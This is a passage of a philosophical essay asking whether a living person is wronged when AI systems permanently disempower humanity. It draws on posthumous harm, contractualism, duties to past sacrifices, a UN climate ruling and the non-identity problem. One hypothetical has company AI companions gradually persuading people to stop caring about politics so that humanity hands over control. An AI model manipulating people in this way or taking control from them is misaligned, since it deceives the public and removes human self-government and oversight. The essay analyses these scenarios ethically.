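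Yet Taylor wants to count the man with false friends as harmed. According to Dees, Taylor's reason is that the man would have wanted to live differently if he had known. This reasoning would also give Maria a loss in version C, since she might have left teaching in 2045. Dees objects that it makes harm far too common. If a schoolfriend secretly liked him, and he would have asked the friend out had he known, the friend would have harmed him by keeping quiet. He adds that the reasoning doesn't clearly exclude the dead. If Maria had known in 2030 what would happen in 2080, she might have lived differently too.

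### Kultgen's repugnant case

In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) argues that the view that people can be harmed after death has an unacceptable consequence. He sets aside the objections about backward causation and the missing victim.

1. If events after a person's death can harm her, then enough small harms of this kind could turn a wonderful life into one that wasn't worth living.
2. We should reject the idea that a wonderful life could turn out not to have been worth living for this reason.
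3. So we should reject the idea that events after a person's death can harm her.

To support the first premise, he imagines Rosa, who dies at a hundred after a life in which almost everything went well. She had one weak desire about the future, that people would say only good things about her. After her death, her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her life was worth a million units and each day's abuse subtracts one. After about 2,740 years her total falls below zero. Placing the harm at the time when she had the desire doesn't help, because her life would then stop being worth living as soon as she formed a weak wish that will fail a million times.

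A critic might say that Rosa's desire can fail only once. Kultgen compares two men who never learn that their partners have deceived them. One partner kisses someone else once, while the other has an affair lasting years. If unfelt harm exists, the second man surely suffers more of it, and any explanation of the difference seems to allow Rosa's harms to accumulate too.

For the second premise, Kultgen considers a man called Will, who has had a splendid life and has two hours left. It would be unreasonable for Will to fear that his life might still turn out not to have been worth living. It would be even stranger for Rosa to kill herself at thirty, giving up seventy excellent years, to protect herself from the cult.

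Kultgen rejects the obvious solution, which is to limit posthumous harm. He argues that if no amount of it could outweigh any harm during life, it would matter less than the slightest dip in someone's euphoria, and nobody would have reason to care about it. If each new insult counted for less, or if insults stopped counting after a certain number, identical events would do different amounts of harm just because of their place in the series. He sees no such pattern among the living. When an enemy follows a travelling salesman from town to town and slanders him in each, the thirtieth slander seems as bad as the first.

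That last claim is also a problem for Kultgen. If every unfelt slander does the same harm, then a million strangers who slandered a happy woman every day of her life could also make that life not worth living, without her ever noticing. The harms add up in the same way whether she is alive or dead, so anyone who believes in unfelt harm to the living already needs a limit on how much it can add up to. Anyone who can't find such a limit should reject version C along with version B.

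The nature of projects limits how much Maria can lose. A project can't fail more than completely, so the most she can lose in 2080 is what her work for self-government added to her life. Later centuries of disempowerment only continue the same failure. The same limit would apply if she were still alive. Kultgen's argument is strongest against theories that count every frustrated wish separately, however little the person had invested in it. A complaint based on Maria's work doesn't need such a theory.

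### Boonin's defence

David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* contains one of the fullest defences of posthumous harm. It rests on three claims, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019). The first is that an act can wrongfully harm a living person without affecting her conscious experience. The second is that, if so, frustrating her desires is one way to do it. The third is that, if frustrating her desires can wrongfully harm her, an act can wrongfully harm her even after she is dead.

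The argument challenges people who accept that harm can be unfelt but are sure it stops at death. Belshaw and Partridge can reject the first claim. Someone who thinks betrayal is bad for us whether or not we mind it can accept the first claim and reject the second. Someone who thinks a desire counts only while we have it will accept the first two claims but not the third.

Boonin doesn't discuss the problem that Kultgen raises, but he does propose weighing felt and unfelt harms by how strongly a person would prefer to avoid each. If her preference to avoid an unfelt harm is twice as strong as her preference to avoid a felt one, the unfelt harm is twice as bad for her. Kultgen points out that he already assumed this about Rosa, so the proposal doesn't stop her harms from adding up. Recent surveys don't settle the dispute. Heathwood's chapter, completed in 2025, mentions Kultgen's argument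 only in a note and ends by saying how hard it is to know whether posthumous harm is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the desire-based case for it controversial.

### What Maria can claim without posthumous harm

The table assumes that Maria taught partly for the sake of self-government, and that this work is part of her own good unless the position in the first column rules that out.

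| Position | Version A: 2045, and she knows | Version B: 2080, after her death | Version C: 2045, and she never knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what affects her experience can harm her (hedonists, Partridge) | Her distress | Nothing | Nothing |
| Harm requires an intrinsic change in her (Belshaw) | Her distress | Nothing | Nothing from the loss itself |
| Unfelt events can harm her, but only while she is alive | Her work fails, and her distress | Nothing | Her work fails |
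| Events after her death can defeat her interests (Pitcher, Feinberg, Luper, Boonin) | Her work fails, and her distress | Part of her work fails | Her work fails |
| Events after her death can damage her life as a whole (Dees) | Her work fails, and her distress | Damage to her life in 2080 | Her work fails |

Versions A and C don't need posthumous harm because Maria is still alive, at 69, when her former pupils lose their say in 2045. A strict opponent of posthumous harm may refuse to count some of what she hoped for, such as her pupils' grandchildren taking their turn, because it would have happened only after her death. But her pupils' own loss happens in her lifetime, and for version C it is enough that a loss can be hers without her feeling it.

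Version B is harder to defend, although people may make the decisions that lead to the loss in 2080 while Maria is still alive. Suppose that in 2035 a company releases a system that creates a one-in-five chance of permanent disempowerment in 2080. If nothing that happens in 2080 can be bad for Maria, then a one-in-five chance of disempowerment that year isn't a chance of anything bad for her. So the company harms her by exposing her to this risk only if the risk makes some difference to her in 2035.

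It matters whether the complainant learns of the loss before she dies. In one of Luper's examples, a colleague tells a dying author that she has stolen the manuscript of the author's book and will destroy it a week after the author's death. Luper thinks the author is now aware of a further blow to her interests. Even someone who denies that the later destruction harms her can agree that the threat spoils her last days. Maria could have a complaint of this sort about 2080, but the company could avoid it by keeping the risk secret.

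The risk may also affect Maria even if she never hears about it, because our reasons for acting depend on the odds at the time. A scientist looking for a cure has less reason to continue if the chance of finding one falls from a half to a tenth, whether or not anyone eventually finds it. Maria turned down better-paid work to stay at the school partly because self-government might last. In 2035 the company lowers the odds of that, so while she is still alive, she is giving up the money for something less likely to succeed. Belshaw and the hedonists won't count this as harm, but someone who accepts an unfelt loss in version C can.

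Unlike a complaint about the loss itself, Maria has this complaint even if humanity is lucky and keeps control, and it is weaker if the risk is small. It covers only risks that people create before 2061. If a company founded in 2070 takes humanity's future away in 2080, and nobody did anything in Maria's lifetime to make this more likely, she has a complaint only if events after her death can harm or wrong her.

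## Getting from a loss to a wrong

An asteroid could destroy the future that Maria has worked for. She would suffer a loss, but nobody would have wronged her. If a company destroys that same future to release a product before its competitor does, it may have wronged her.

A wrong needs an agent, someone who could have acted differently. In a gradual disempowerment, this agent is hard to find because each firm can truthfully say that humanity would have lost control anyway. But we can blame people for failing to prevent damage that others cause. Suppose twenty factories each release a harmless amount of waste into a river, and together they kill the fish. A fisherman can't say which factory ruined him, but he can ask why the river authority let all twenty continue. Maria can ask the same about governments that could have slowed the firms down and didn't.

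The agent must also have owed something to Maria. If Tom promises Ann that he will feed her neighbour's cat and then forgets, the cat goes hungry, but he has broken his word to Ann. So a duty to one person can be about what happens to somebody else. People could likewise owe it to Maria not to do certain things to later generations, even if those generations have no complaint.

Finally, the agent must have given her interest too little weight. A council that closes a road to repair a gas leak may bankrupt the café on the corner. It hasn't wronged the owner if there was no other way to make the street safe, but it would have wronged her if it had closed the road so that an official could park there, even though she would have lost the same amount.

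### A principle that Maria could reject

Scanlon's contractualism is an account of what people owe one another that judges acts by principles nobody could reasonably reject. To test an act, we compare a principle that allows it with one that forbids it, looking at the burdens each would put on people in every position if it applied to everybody. If somebody's objection to allowing the act is stronger than anybody's objection to forbidding it, she can reasonably reject the principle that allows it, and the act is wrong.

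Scanlon compares people's positions rather than their personalities. Maria can object to a principle as someone who has put much of her working life into something that only later people can complete, as a great many people have. She can't reject it just because she happens to feel strongly about self-government.

Suppose a principle allowed companies to end human self-government permanently whenever this was profitable. Maria could object that a company might then undo her life's work for money. A shareholder could object that a principle forbidding this would lower his dividend. Maria's objection seems clearly stronger. Her objection would be much harder to compare with that of someone who needed the company's product to stay alive.

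In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied Scanlon's test to human extinction. She considered four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She concluded that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only these give any actual person an objection. If everyone happily agreed to have no more children, it is hard to see whom they would wrong.

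In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply that nothing in Scanlon's theory itself rules out claims by people who might never exist. They draw on Parfit's argument that coming into existence can be good for a person. If they are right, people who might never exist may also have a complaint, but Maria's complaint doesn't depend on their argument, because she already exists.

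The posterity complaint fits less clearly among the effects that Finneron-Burns allows. In version A, Maria's distress at the news might count as a trauma. In version C, she never hears the news, and she suffers no pain, early death or trauma. If those are the only effects that matter, she has no objection.

But Scanlon's test doesn't require a person to feel an effect for it to count. It depends on what a person has reason to want in her own life, and people have reason to want more than pleasant feelings. If Maria's work fails in 2045, that affects her whether or not she finds out, and a contractualist who accepts that unfelt events can harm us should count it among the effects on existing people.

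Finneron-Burns could answer that this argument reintroduces the loss of civilisation under another name. It does, but only for people who have a personal stake in civilisation. Someone who only admires human self-government can't cite its loss to reject a principle. Someone who has spent thirty years working for it can, but her objection is only as strong as her own loss is large.

### Michael's liver

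Under Scanlon's test, Maria's claim seems rather general. She could better explain why anyone owes her in particular if she could show that other people have a duty not to waste what she has given up. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue for such a duty to the dead.

In their main example, Liver Transplant, Jeff needs a new liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no obligation to help, donates part of his liver to Jeff. The operation will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

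Most people would say that Jeff has treated Michael badly. Yet Jeff's drinking doesn't shorten Michael's life, since Michael would have lost the ten years anyway. It changes how much good his sacrifice did. Kaczmarek and Beard call the thought behind this judgment the Moral Worthwhileness Intuition. It is the idea that a sacrifice is less morally worthwhile than it might have been if the person who receives its benefits fails to make full use of them.

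According to the Unfinished Business Account, if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty because she reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs her. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for future generations. On this account, if we caused our own extinction, we would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

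The legal philosopher Carl Wellman held that the dead have no rights, but that duties to people can continue after they die. If I promise a dying friend that I will look after her dog, I still have to do it after her funeral. On this view, we can owe something to a person who no longer exists even if the dead can't be harmed.

Wellman's idea doesn't apply well to some of our forebears, though. Nobody alive today had been born when a soldier died at Waterloo in 1815, so none of us had a duty to him that could outlast him. The idea applies better to Maria, because the people building AI systems in 2035 are her contemporaries. If they owe her something then, her death in 2061 needn't release them from it.

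Sacrifices can also come to nothing through bad luck. If Jeff had followed every instruction and his body had rejected the liver, Michael's ten years would have achieved just as little, but Jeff would have done nothing wrong. The account is therefore best read as a principle about what people do with a sacrifice rather than a guarantee that the sacrifice will achieve its aim. If an asteroid ended humanity, our forebears' sacrifices would be less worthwhile, but no one would have wronged them.

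Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, say that people who leave unfinished business to others expect them to respond to moral reasons, not to their benefactors' "wishes, dreams and hopes". So a forebear who misjudged what we would need can still have a claim on us. But the account as they state it doesn't seem to cover a conscript who fought because the army would have shot him if he hadn't, since he made no voluntary sacrifice for posterity.

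People could also use sacrifices to extort others. A stranger might give up his career to write your biography, for example, and then tell you that you have to lead an interesting life. Kaczmarek and Beard limit such demands in two ways. Nobody can oblige you to make a greater sacrifice than she made herself, and obligations to the past should decide what we do only if they broadly fit our long-term interests and our conception of a good life. These limits protect you from the biographer, but they also mean that our forebears couldn't oblige us to keep humanity going however much we had to sacrifice.

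### A new kitchen

Finneron-Burns replied to them in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. She doesn't think they have betrayed her trust, because they never agreed to anything, and we have no agreement with our forebears either.

Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified, because setting up the fund would mean giving up a kitchen they badly want, and that might be too much to ask of them. On their view, she trusted the neighbours simply by expecting them to do what they ought to do with the money, even without an agreement.

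Finneron-Burns seems right about the neighbours' kitchen. If you give people money without conditions, you may be disappointed by what they do with it, but it is theirs to spend. Jeff's case is different, partly because Michael gave up so much and partly because Jeff gets almost nothing of value in exchange for the liver, whereas the neighbours at least get a kitchen.

She also finds it unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means. If it means realising all of them, hardly anyone has ever managed it. If it means realising a fair amount, we may already have done enough for most of our forebears. The people who helped to eradicate smallpox made enormous sacrifices, and billions of people have since lived without fear of it. If humanity later came to an end, it would be odd to say that their work hadn't been worthwhile.

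Kaczmarek and Beard reply that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, that more worthwhile is always better, and that they never meant to divide sacrifices into the worthwhile and the wasted. In their view, whether we have an obligation depends on how much difference we could make to a sacrifice's worth, how much we would have to give up to do so, and how well the obligation fits with burdens we are inclined to bear anyway. They now also suspect that their principle is too narrow, because it ignores people who give up more than anyone could gain. If a man spends his life savings to give a friend one happy year, the friend arguably wrongs him by wasting that year.

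The idea of degrees is a good answer to Finneron-Burns, but it also makes the argument weaker for the distant dead, because most of the benefits of their sacrifices have already arrived. The argument is strongest for people whose sacrifices have produced very little so far, with nearly all the benefits still to come, and many of those people are alive today.

Finneron-Burns's other criticism concerns who benefits if humanity survives. Jeff clearly stood to gain from the liver. If the beneficiary is humanity as a whole, she thinks it gains only a longer lifespan. If the beneficiaries are future people, the argument assumes that bringing people into existence benefits them, which many contractualists deny.

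Kaczmarek and Beard deny that humanity gains only time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. The species survives, but its traditions, its history and the ties between parents and children do not. They accept that existence can benefit people. They say that if creating a miserable life can harm the person who lives it, it is arbitrary to deny that creating a good life can benefit the person who lives it. They note that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm and may have averted a nuclear war, although many of us would never have been born if the war had happened.

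Our gratitude to Petrov for saving the world is real, but we might feel it without thinking that he did each of us a favour. The dispute continues. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns of Western University says her research on extinction includes whether we owe it to our ancestors to preserve the species.

### People who are making sacrifices now

In their reply, Kaczmarek and Beard describe the duty as one to "past (and present) people", though nearly all of their argument is about past people. The living are in some ways a better case for such a duty. Maria turned down better-paid work to prepare children for public life. She can say what the sacrifice was for, and as of 2026 most of its benefits are still to come.

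The problem of who benefits is also easier to solve for disempowerment than for extinction. Maria's pupils and her daughter already exist, and she is trying to give them a say in how the world is run. We can see what they would gain without assuming that existence is a benefit. The problem remains for people born later, but Maria has enough beneficiaries without them.

Maria's case also differs from Jeff's in who wastes the gift. Jeff wastes his own, and we hesitate to tell people what they must do with things that others have given them. Maria's complaint is against a company that takes the gift away from the people she meant it for. Suppose a woman spends ten years planting a garden on town land for whoever comes to live there, and a developer bulldozes it for fun the day before the first families arrive. The families go somewhere just as pleasant and never hear about the garden. The woman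 has a complaint against the developer even if the families don't, and her complaint doesn't depend on anyone being obliged to enjoy gardens.

The strength of a person's claim depends on the size of their sacrifice. The Unfinished Business Account concerns great sacrifices, and accepting a modest salary may not be one. Someone who spent eight years in prison for demanding free elections has a far stronger claim than Maria. But if worthwhileness comes in degrees, claims presumably do too, so a small sacrifice should support a weak claim.

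In version C she can also complain that, between 2045 and 2061, people who know that self-government is over let her keep giving things up for it. Similarly, a charity that has secretly cancelled a hospital wrongs its donors if it keeps collecting their money, even if it spends the money on something useful. But this complaint is about deceit, not about losing the future.

The argument is weaker when the disempowered future is a good one. Kaczmarek and Beard want beneficiaries to respond to moral reasons rather than their benefactors' wishes. If AI rule makes Maria's pupils healthier, richer and happier than they would have made themselves, someone could say that her work has been more worthwhile than she had hoped, since she wanted to help children and they are doing very well. Similarly, if Finneron-Burns's neighbours had ignored the college fund and found their children something even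 better, she could hardly accuse them of wasting her money.

Maria has to reply that self-government was worth having for its own sake, apart from any comfort it brought. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) gives her some help. Despite the title, its idea differs from Kaczmarek and Beard's. It starts from Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it involves unfinished long-term endeavours.

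Knutzen distinguishes the value of keeping something going from the value of getting closer to a goal. People can go on making art forever without getting nearer to finishing it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get further than the last. Knutzen finds a future in which people discover a unified theory of physics more meaningful than one in which they are equally well off but never discover it, and concludes that progress can matter even when it doesn't improve anybody's welfare.

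Science may be the wrong example for Maria, since AI systems could well finish it without us. But Knutzen's list of worthy goals also includes human freedom, and a permanently disempowered humanity can never complete the work of governing itself well, however comfortable it is. Knutzen argues that goals such as justice can't explain why humanity should continue, because they only tell us how people should live if it does. This restriction doesn't affect Maria's case, because humanity does continue in her world.

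Knutzen also explains how an early contributor could share in a later success. The whole team wins a relay race even though only one runner crosses the finish line, and this would still be true if the race lasted several lifetimes. By the same reasoning, if somebody snatches the baton from the last runner, all the earlier runners lose too.

Knutzen would be uncomfortable with this use of the example. Knutzen thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's achievements mainly because of our own small contribution, treats their value as impersonal, and is sceptical about duties to make past sacrifices worthwhile. This is a fair warning about motives, since Maria should want people to govern themselves chiefly because it is good that they do. But she may still have a complaint of her own, just as a runner who wants her team to win for its own sake can complain, as a member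 of the team, when someone steals the baton.

### Whether the living may bind their descendants

Maria may seem to be trying to rule people who haven't been born. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, and suggested in 1789 that every law should lapse after nineteen years. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees defends Edmund Burke's view of society as a partnership between past, present and future. But even he sets limits on our obligations to respect the legacy of the past, arguing that traditions should not play certain roles in holding a society together.

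Maria's complaint is against whoever leaves her descendants unable to decide for themselves, and it requires nothing of the descendants. The objection would succeed if she said that later generations had to keep her school open or keep her country's parliament. They may choose their rulers by lottery instead, and she has to accept that, just as a father who leaves his daughter a house has to accept her selling it. But he could object if a lodger changed the locks and kept her out.

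Jefferson's principle supports her position. Anyone who permanently hands control to AI systems binds every later generation, and much more tightly than a constitution could, because people can amend or overthrow a constitution.

The same principle restricts what she can ask for. If her generation banned advanced AI and somehow made the ban impossible to repeal, it would also be deciding for everyone who came later. Her complaint supports leaving later generations the choice, including the choice to rely on AI systems for nearly everything. If people who were tired of politics handed the work of government to AI systems but kept the power to take it back, they would have all the leisure they wanted, and Maria would have much less to object to.

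### Whether anyone has a right that her hopes succeed

People's life's work often fails without anyone having wronged them. A novelist may find no readers, a shopkeeper may lose her customers to a better shop, and a missionary may preach for forty years and convert nobody. None of them had a right to succeed, and if Maria's complaint implied that they did, we would have to reject it.

In these examples the work fails because other people make choices they are entitled to make. The townspeople don't owe it to the missionary to convert. Similarly, Maria would have no complaint if her pupils grew up, had every chance to take part in public life and chose to go fishing instead. She has a complaint only if somebody makes it impossible for them to take part.

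A critic can ask which of Maria's rights the company has violated. If the shopkeeper's rival burns down her shop, he destroys her property, but Maria doesn't own the future. Still, people can sometimes be wronged by the destruction of something they don't own. Suppose a rich man buys every copy of a novel and destroys them so that nobody can ever read it. He owns the copies, and the novelist has had her royalties, but most of us would think he had wronged her. Similarly, copyright law in many countries lets an artist object when a buyer mutilates a work she has sold.

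The novelist can demand that people not destroy her work without a good enough reason. If the paper turned out to be poisonous, he could burn every copy without wronging her. Maria has the same kind of claim. Her interest has to be counted, but other interests may outweigh it. If the company never considered people in her position, or decided that a few months' lead over its competitor mattered more, it has wronged her.

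### The Torres Strait islanders

A complaint in international law resembles Maria's in several ways. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023) concern Daniel Billy and seven others from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, off the north coast of Australia. In 2019 they complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia had done too little to protect them from climate change. The Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, decided the case in July 2022.

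The islanders said that the island of Masig was losing about a metre of land a year, and that a tidal surge had destroyed family graves and scattered the remains. They said the seasons had changed so much that it was harder to pass on their traditional knowledge, and that their most important ceremonies had meaning only on their own land. One islander, Yessie Mosby, feared that his children would have to live on somebody else's land after their culture had died out.

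The Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home, private life and family under article 17 of the Covenant, and their right to enjoy their minority culture under article 27. Members of the community had been warning of the threat since the 1990s, and Australia had been slow to start building sea walls. It had therefore failed to protect their collective ability "to transmit to their children and future generations their culture and traditions".

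The right belonged to the islanders who complained, and the Committee did not treat them as representing people not yet born. It noted that article 27 rights are individual but depend on the group's ability to maintain its culture. Maria's complaint is likewise her own, but whether anyone has wronged her depends on what happens to something she shares with other people.

The Committee did not accept that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because Australia still had ten to fifteen years to protect them or, if necessary, relocate them. Relocation would not have answered the complaint about culture, because Australia had not disputed that the islanders couldn't practise theirs on the mainland. A safe and comfortable life elsewhere would have met the claim about life but not the one about culture, and something similar is true of a comfortable disempowerment.

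Australia argued that a risk of losing a culture in the future is not a present violation, and that no single country causes climate change. The Committee answered that claimants must show that a state has already impaired their rights or is about to, and that the islanders faced more than a theoretical risk because serious damage was already happening. It also noted that Australia was a large emitter. But it faulted Australia for delaying the sea walls, which Australia could have built alone. Like the river authority, Australia could be at fault for failing to protect people from damage that many others had helped to cause.

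Committee member Carlos Gómez Martínez dissented, saying that the Committee hadn't explained why Australia's measures were good enough for the right to life but not for the other two rights. Gentian Zyberi, another member, agreed with the result but thought the Committee should have tied the duty to protect the islanders' culture more clearly to cutting emissions, since no sea wall will be enough in the end without cuts.

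The decision only partly supports Maria. Article 27 protects minorities, and humanity as a whole is not a minority. The islanders were already losing land, graves and crops, whereas in version B Maria loses nothing she could point to in her lifetime. The Committee found violations of articles 17 and 27, so it saw no need to examine the separate claims made for the children. It also did not have to decide whether a culture's disappearance after the claimants' deaths would have violated their rights if nothing had gone wrong during their lives.

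In its response, the Australian Government (2023) acknowledged "deeply meaningful impacts on culture and ritual" in the islands. Australian courts have so far been less receptive than the Committee. National Indigenous Times' *Traditional Owners continue fight for climate justice in Torres Strait* reports that in a separate case in 2025, the judge, Michael Wigney, agreed that climate change had already damaged the region and put the islanders' culture at risk. But he ruled that, under the law of negligence, the government owed no duty of care over its climate policy and the islanders could not be compensated for cultural loss. The islanders appealed, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) includes an outline of the oral submissions from the hearing that July.

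## Testing the complaint against person-affecting objections

People who hold a person-affecting view should be receptive to Maria's complaint, because they ask whom an act is bad for, and she can answer that it is bad for her. But they may suspect that she is really complaining on behalf of people who don't exist yet and have no complaint of their own.

### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

Some person-affecting principles are about outcomes and others are about acts. *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology* discusses a principle about outcomes that Parfit named the Narrow Telic Principle, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The No Complainants Claim is the principle that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody.

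Maria's case might satisfy the principle about acts without satisfying the one about outcomes. Suppose the AI systems that take control in 2045 also cure a heart disease that would have killed her in 2050. She gains eleven good years and loses part of the point of her work. If the years are worth more to her than what she loses, the new world isn't worse for her overall. But the company that built the systems may still have wronged her if it could have released the cure without taking control from anyone.

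Maria's objection alone would not make disempowerment wrong under either principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* formulates the person-affecting intuition as only a necessary condition for wrongness.

The complainant must also be a victim, not just someone who can justifiably blame the agent. Replying to James Sterba, Parfit (1987) pointed out that if being able to justifiably blame the agent were enough, every wrong would have a complainant, since wrongdoers can blame themselves.

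### The non-identity problem in version A

Climate activists often say that future generations have a right to inherit a sustainable world, but Sinclair (2020) remarks in *Why should we care if humans die out?* that it is surprisingly difficult to explain why. The difficulty is that who is born depends on when people conceive, as Clare's case illustrated and as Parfit (1984) set out in *The Non-Identity Problem*. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

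Applied to version A, the problem takes the form of an argument that nobody did anything wrong in 2045.

1. People conceived after the loss of control would not have existed if humanity had kept control.
2. Their lives are well worth living, so the loss is not bad for them.
3. The loss is not bad for anyone else.
4. An act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone.
5. So it was not wrong to take control away from humanity.

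Philosophers usually attack the fourth step or the second. Maria attacks the third.

Parfit's cases make the third step easy to overlook. In the case he called Depletion, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for people over the next two centuries and much worse for the different people who come later. Parfit stipulates that the people alive at the time gain, but he means in their quality of life. If some of them had spent their working lives on something meant for the third century, Depletion would be bad for them in at least one respect.

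The table shows where version A leaves three groups of people, assuming that the decisive act takes place in 2045.

| | Would they have existed if humanity had kept control? | Complaint about their own loss of a say | Posterity complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, aged 69 in 2045 | Yes | Yes, but separate from her complaint about posterity | Yes, if she worked partly so that later people would govern themselves |
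| Her daughter, aged 34 in 2045 | Yes | Yes, for the rest of her life | Only if she has put something of her own into the future |
| People conceived after 2045 | No | Perhaps none, because the alternative for them was never to exist | Perhaps none, for the same reason |

The date of the act matters more than the date of the loss. If a company releases the system in 2040, a child conceived in 2042 may owe her existence to the release, even though she is born before anyone loses control.

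The third group's position is uncertain because some philosophers think an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man will pay them to hand it over as a slave. Many people think this wrongs the child, even if its life is worth living. A woman born in 2120 might likewise object to having been brought into the world under AI rule. Her complaint is weaker than the slave's, since nobody owns her and she runs her own daily life.

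She might also appeal to probabilities. In 2045 the chance that she would exist was tiny whether or not humanity kept control, because so many accidents had to go the right way. So it isn't clear that the loss of control improved her chances of existing, and if self-government would have made her life better, the loss may have made her prospects worse. The difficulty is that she now knows how the accidents turned out, and that they would have turned out differently if humanity had kept control.

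Maria's complaint doesn't depend on either reply, but if one succeeds, people born later have complaints too. The non-identity problem also matters less if the AI systems treat people badly. On the Person-Affecting View as Pummer describes it, we are morally required not to create miserable people, but not required to create happy ones. If disempowerment is comfortable, however, the third group may have no complaint.

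Maria's daughter loses her say with perhaps half her life left, and she can object to this even if she has never thought about future generations. Her complaint is separate from her mother's, though the two are easy to confuse, and only she can give it up. Suppose that after 2045 the company offers her a large sum for the loss of her say, and she gladly accepts. She has settled her own claim, but she has no authority to settle her mother's. Likewise, Maria could forgive the company for undoing her life's work without forgiving it for what it did to her daughter.

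### Whether Maria is borrowing value from future people

A critic can use the non-identity problem against Maria. If AI rule isn't worse for anyone conceived after 2045, human self-government wouldn't have been better for them either, so the critic can ask why she wants it for them. She may think a self-governing future is better even though it is better for nobody, but the person-affecting view denies that kind of value. If she instead thinks it would be better for those people, she is mistaken, and it is hard to see why anyone should protect a hope that rests on a mistake.

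In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves raises a similar dilemma about his claim that we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves thinks that if the important fact is that they matter *to us*, this interest adds nothing to our love of humanity and our attachment to other things. If the important fact is just that they matter, she thinks it adds nothing to the broadly utilitarian account, on which we should care about future people because their welfare counts as much as anyone else's.

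Maria can answer that people often want something for the future without thinking that its absence would be bad for someone who never exists. In *A good exit*, Handfield borrows a comparison from the philosopher James Lenman. A couple who had planned to raise children discover that they can't have any. They have lost one of their most cherished hopes, and their grief makes sense even if no unconceived child has missed out. They also don't have to believe that every extra child makes the world better.

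Attachment explains how this is possible. In his Oxford lectures, Scheffler gave the example of an antique rug that has been in someone's family for generations. The owner has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for other antique rugs, even equally fine ones. He drew on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought every sane person is somewhat biased in favour of valuable things that already exist, and regrets their destruction even when something better replaces them. Maria can be attached in this way to humanity's practice of governing itself. She has known it all her life, and she wants *it* to continue, which is different from wanting the future to contain as much value as possible.

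Maria, unlike an attached well-wisher, has done work of her own, and Greaves's dilemma seems too quick on this point. A man who loves his sick brother has reason to want him to recover. If he has also spent ten years nursing him, the recovery would be the success of something he did. He wouldn't have nursed his brother without loving him, but the nursing gives him something more to lose.

Anyone who thinks a project is worthwhile only if it benefits someone can still ask whom Maria's project benefits. Maria can point to her pupils and her daughter, who exist in any case. But some of her work is meant for people not yet conceived, and to defend that part she has to say that some things are worth doing even though they make nobody better off than that person would otherwise have been. A person-affecting view about outcomes or wrong acts allows this, since it isn't a view about which projects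 are worthwhile. However, the reply will not persuade someone who came to the view because she thinks all value is value for somebody.

### Attitudes that change, or that someone changes

Maria loses something because she cared about self-government and worked for it. A generation that cared about nothing beyond its own lifetime would have no such loss, so nobody could wrong its members in this way. Maria has to accept this, but it seems less of a problem because those people could still object to losing their own say.

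Somebody could also produce the indifference deliberately, which is more troubling. Suppose that from 2035 a company's AI companions gently persuade people that they would be better off without the burden of politics. By 2045 Maria, like almost everyone else, doesn't mind losing control. If complaints depend on attitudes, the company seems to have removed Maria's complaint in advance.

But Maria's earlier work matters as well as her attitude in 2045. By 2035 she had spent many years preparing children for public life, and the company can't undo that by changing her mind. The persuasion also makes things worse for her. If a man turns his wife against her brother so that she won't mind when he cheats the brother, he has also taken her brother from her. Maria would have grounds to object both to the loss of control and to the way the company stopped her from caring about it. She would have less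 to complain about if she had heard honest arguments from both sides and decided that AI systems should govern.

This reply doesn't apply to children whom the AI companions raise from birth. They never form the attachment, so nobody takes it from them. They might object to their upbringing, as someone might object to never having heard music, but that objection is about their own lives, not posterity. So if humanity loses its future slowly enough, over two or three generations, each generation may have a weaker complaint about posterity than the one before. This is a serious weakness of the complaint in the gradual case that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

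Greaves agrees that many people want what they do to be needed by later generations, but she doubts that this concern is healthy. She points out that mindfulness would teach us to appreciate the here and now for its own sake. Perhaps we would suffer less if we took this advice, but that wouldn't show that people who haven't taken it lose nothing, just as a widow has still lost her husband even though she could have avoided that loss by never marrying.

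Greaves makes another point that is harder to answer. Given that later generations will exist, a life that does something for them may be better than one that ignores them. It doesn't follow that their existence makes us better off, since we might have lived just as well in a different way if we had known that nobody would come after us. For Maria, the comparison would be between preparing citizens in a world that stays free and, for example, teaching the violin in a world that doesn't. If the second life would have been as good, one could argue that she didn't need a free future to live well. But by 2045 she is 69 and has already spent her career preparing citizens. Greaves's point has more force for a twenty-year-old who learns before choosing a career that the world won't stay free.

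### Counting Maria's daughter twice

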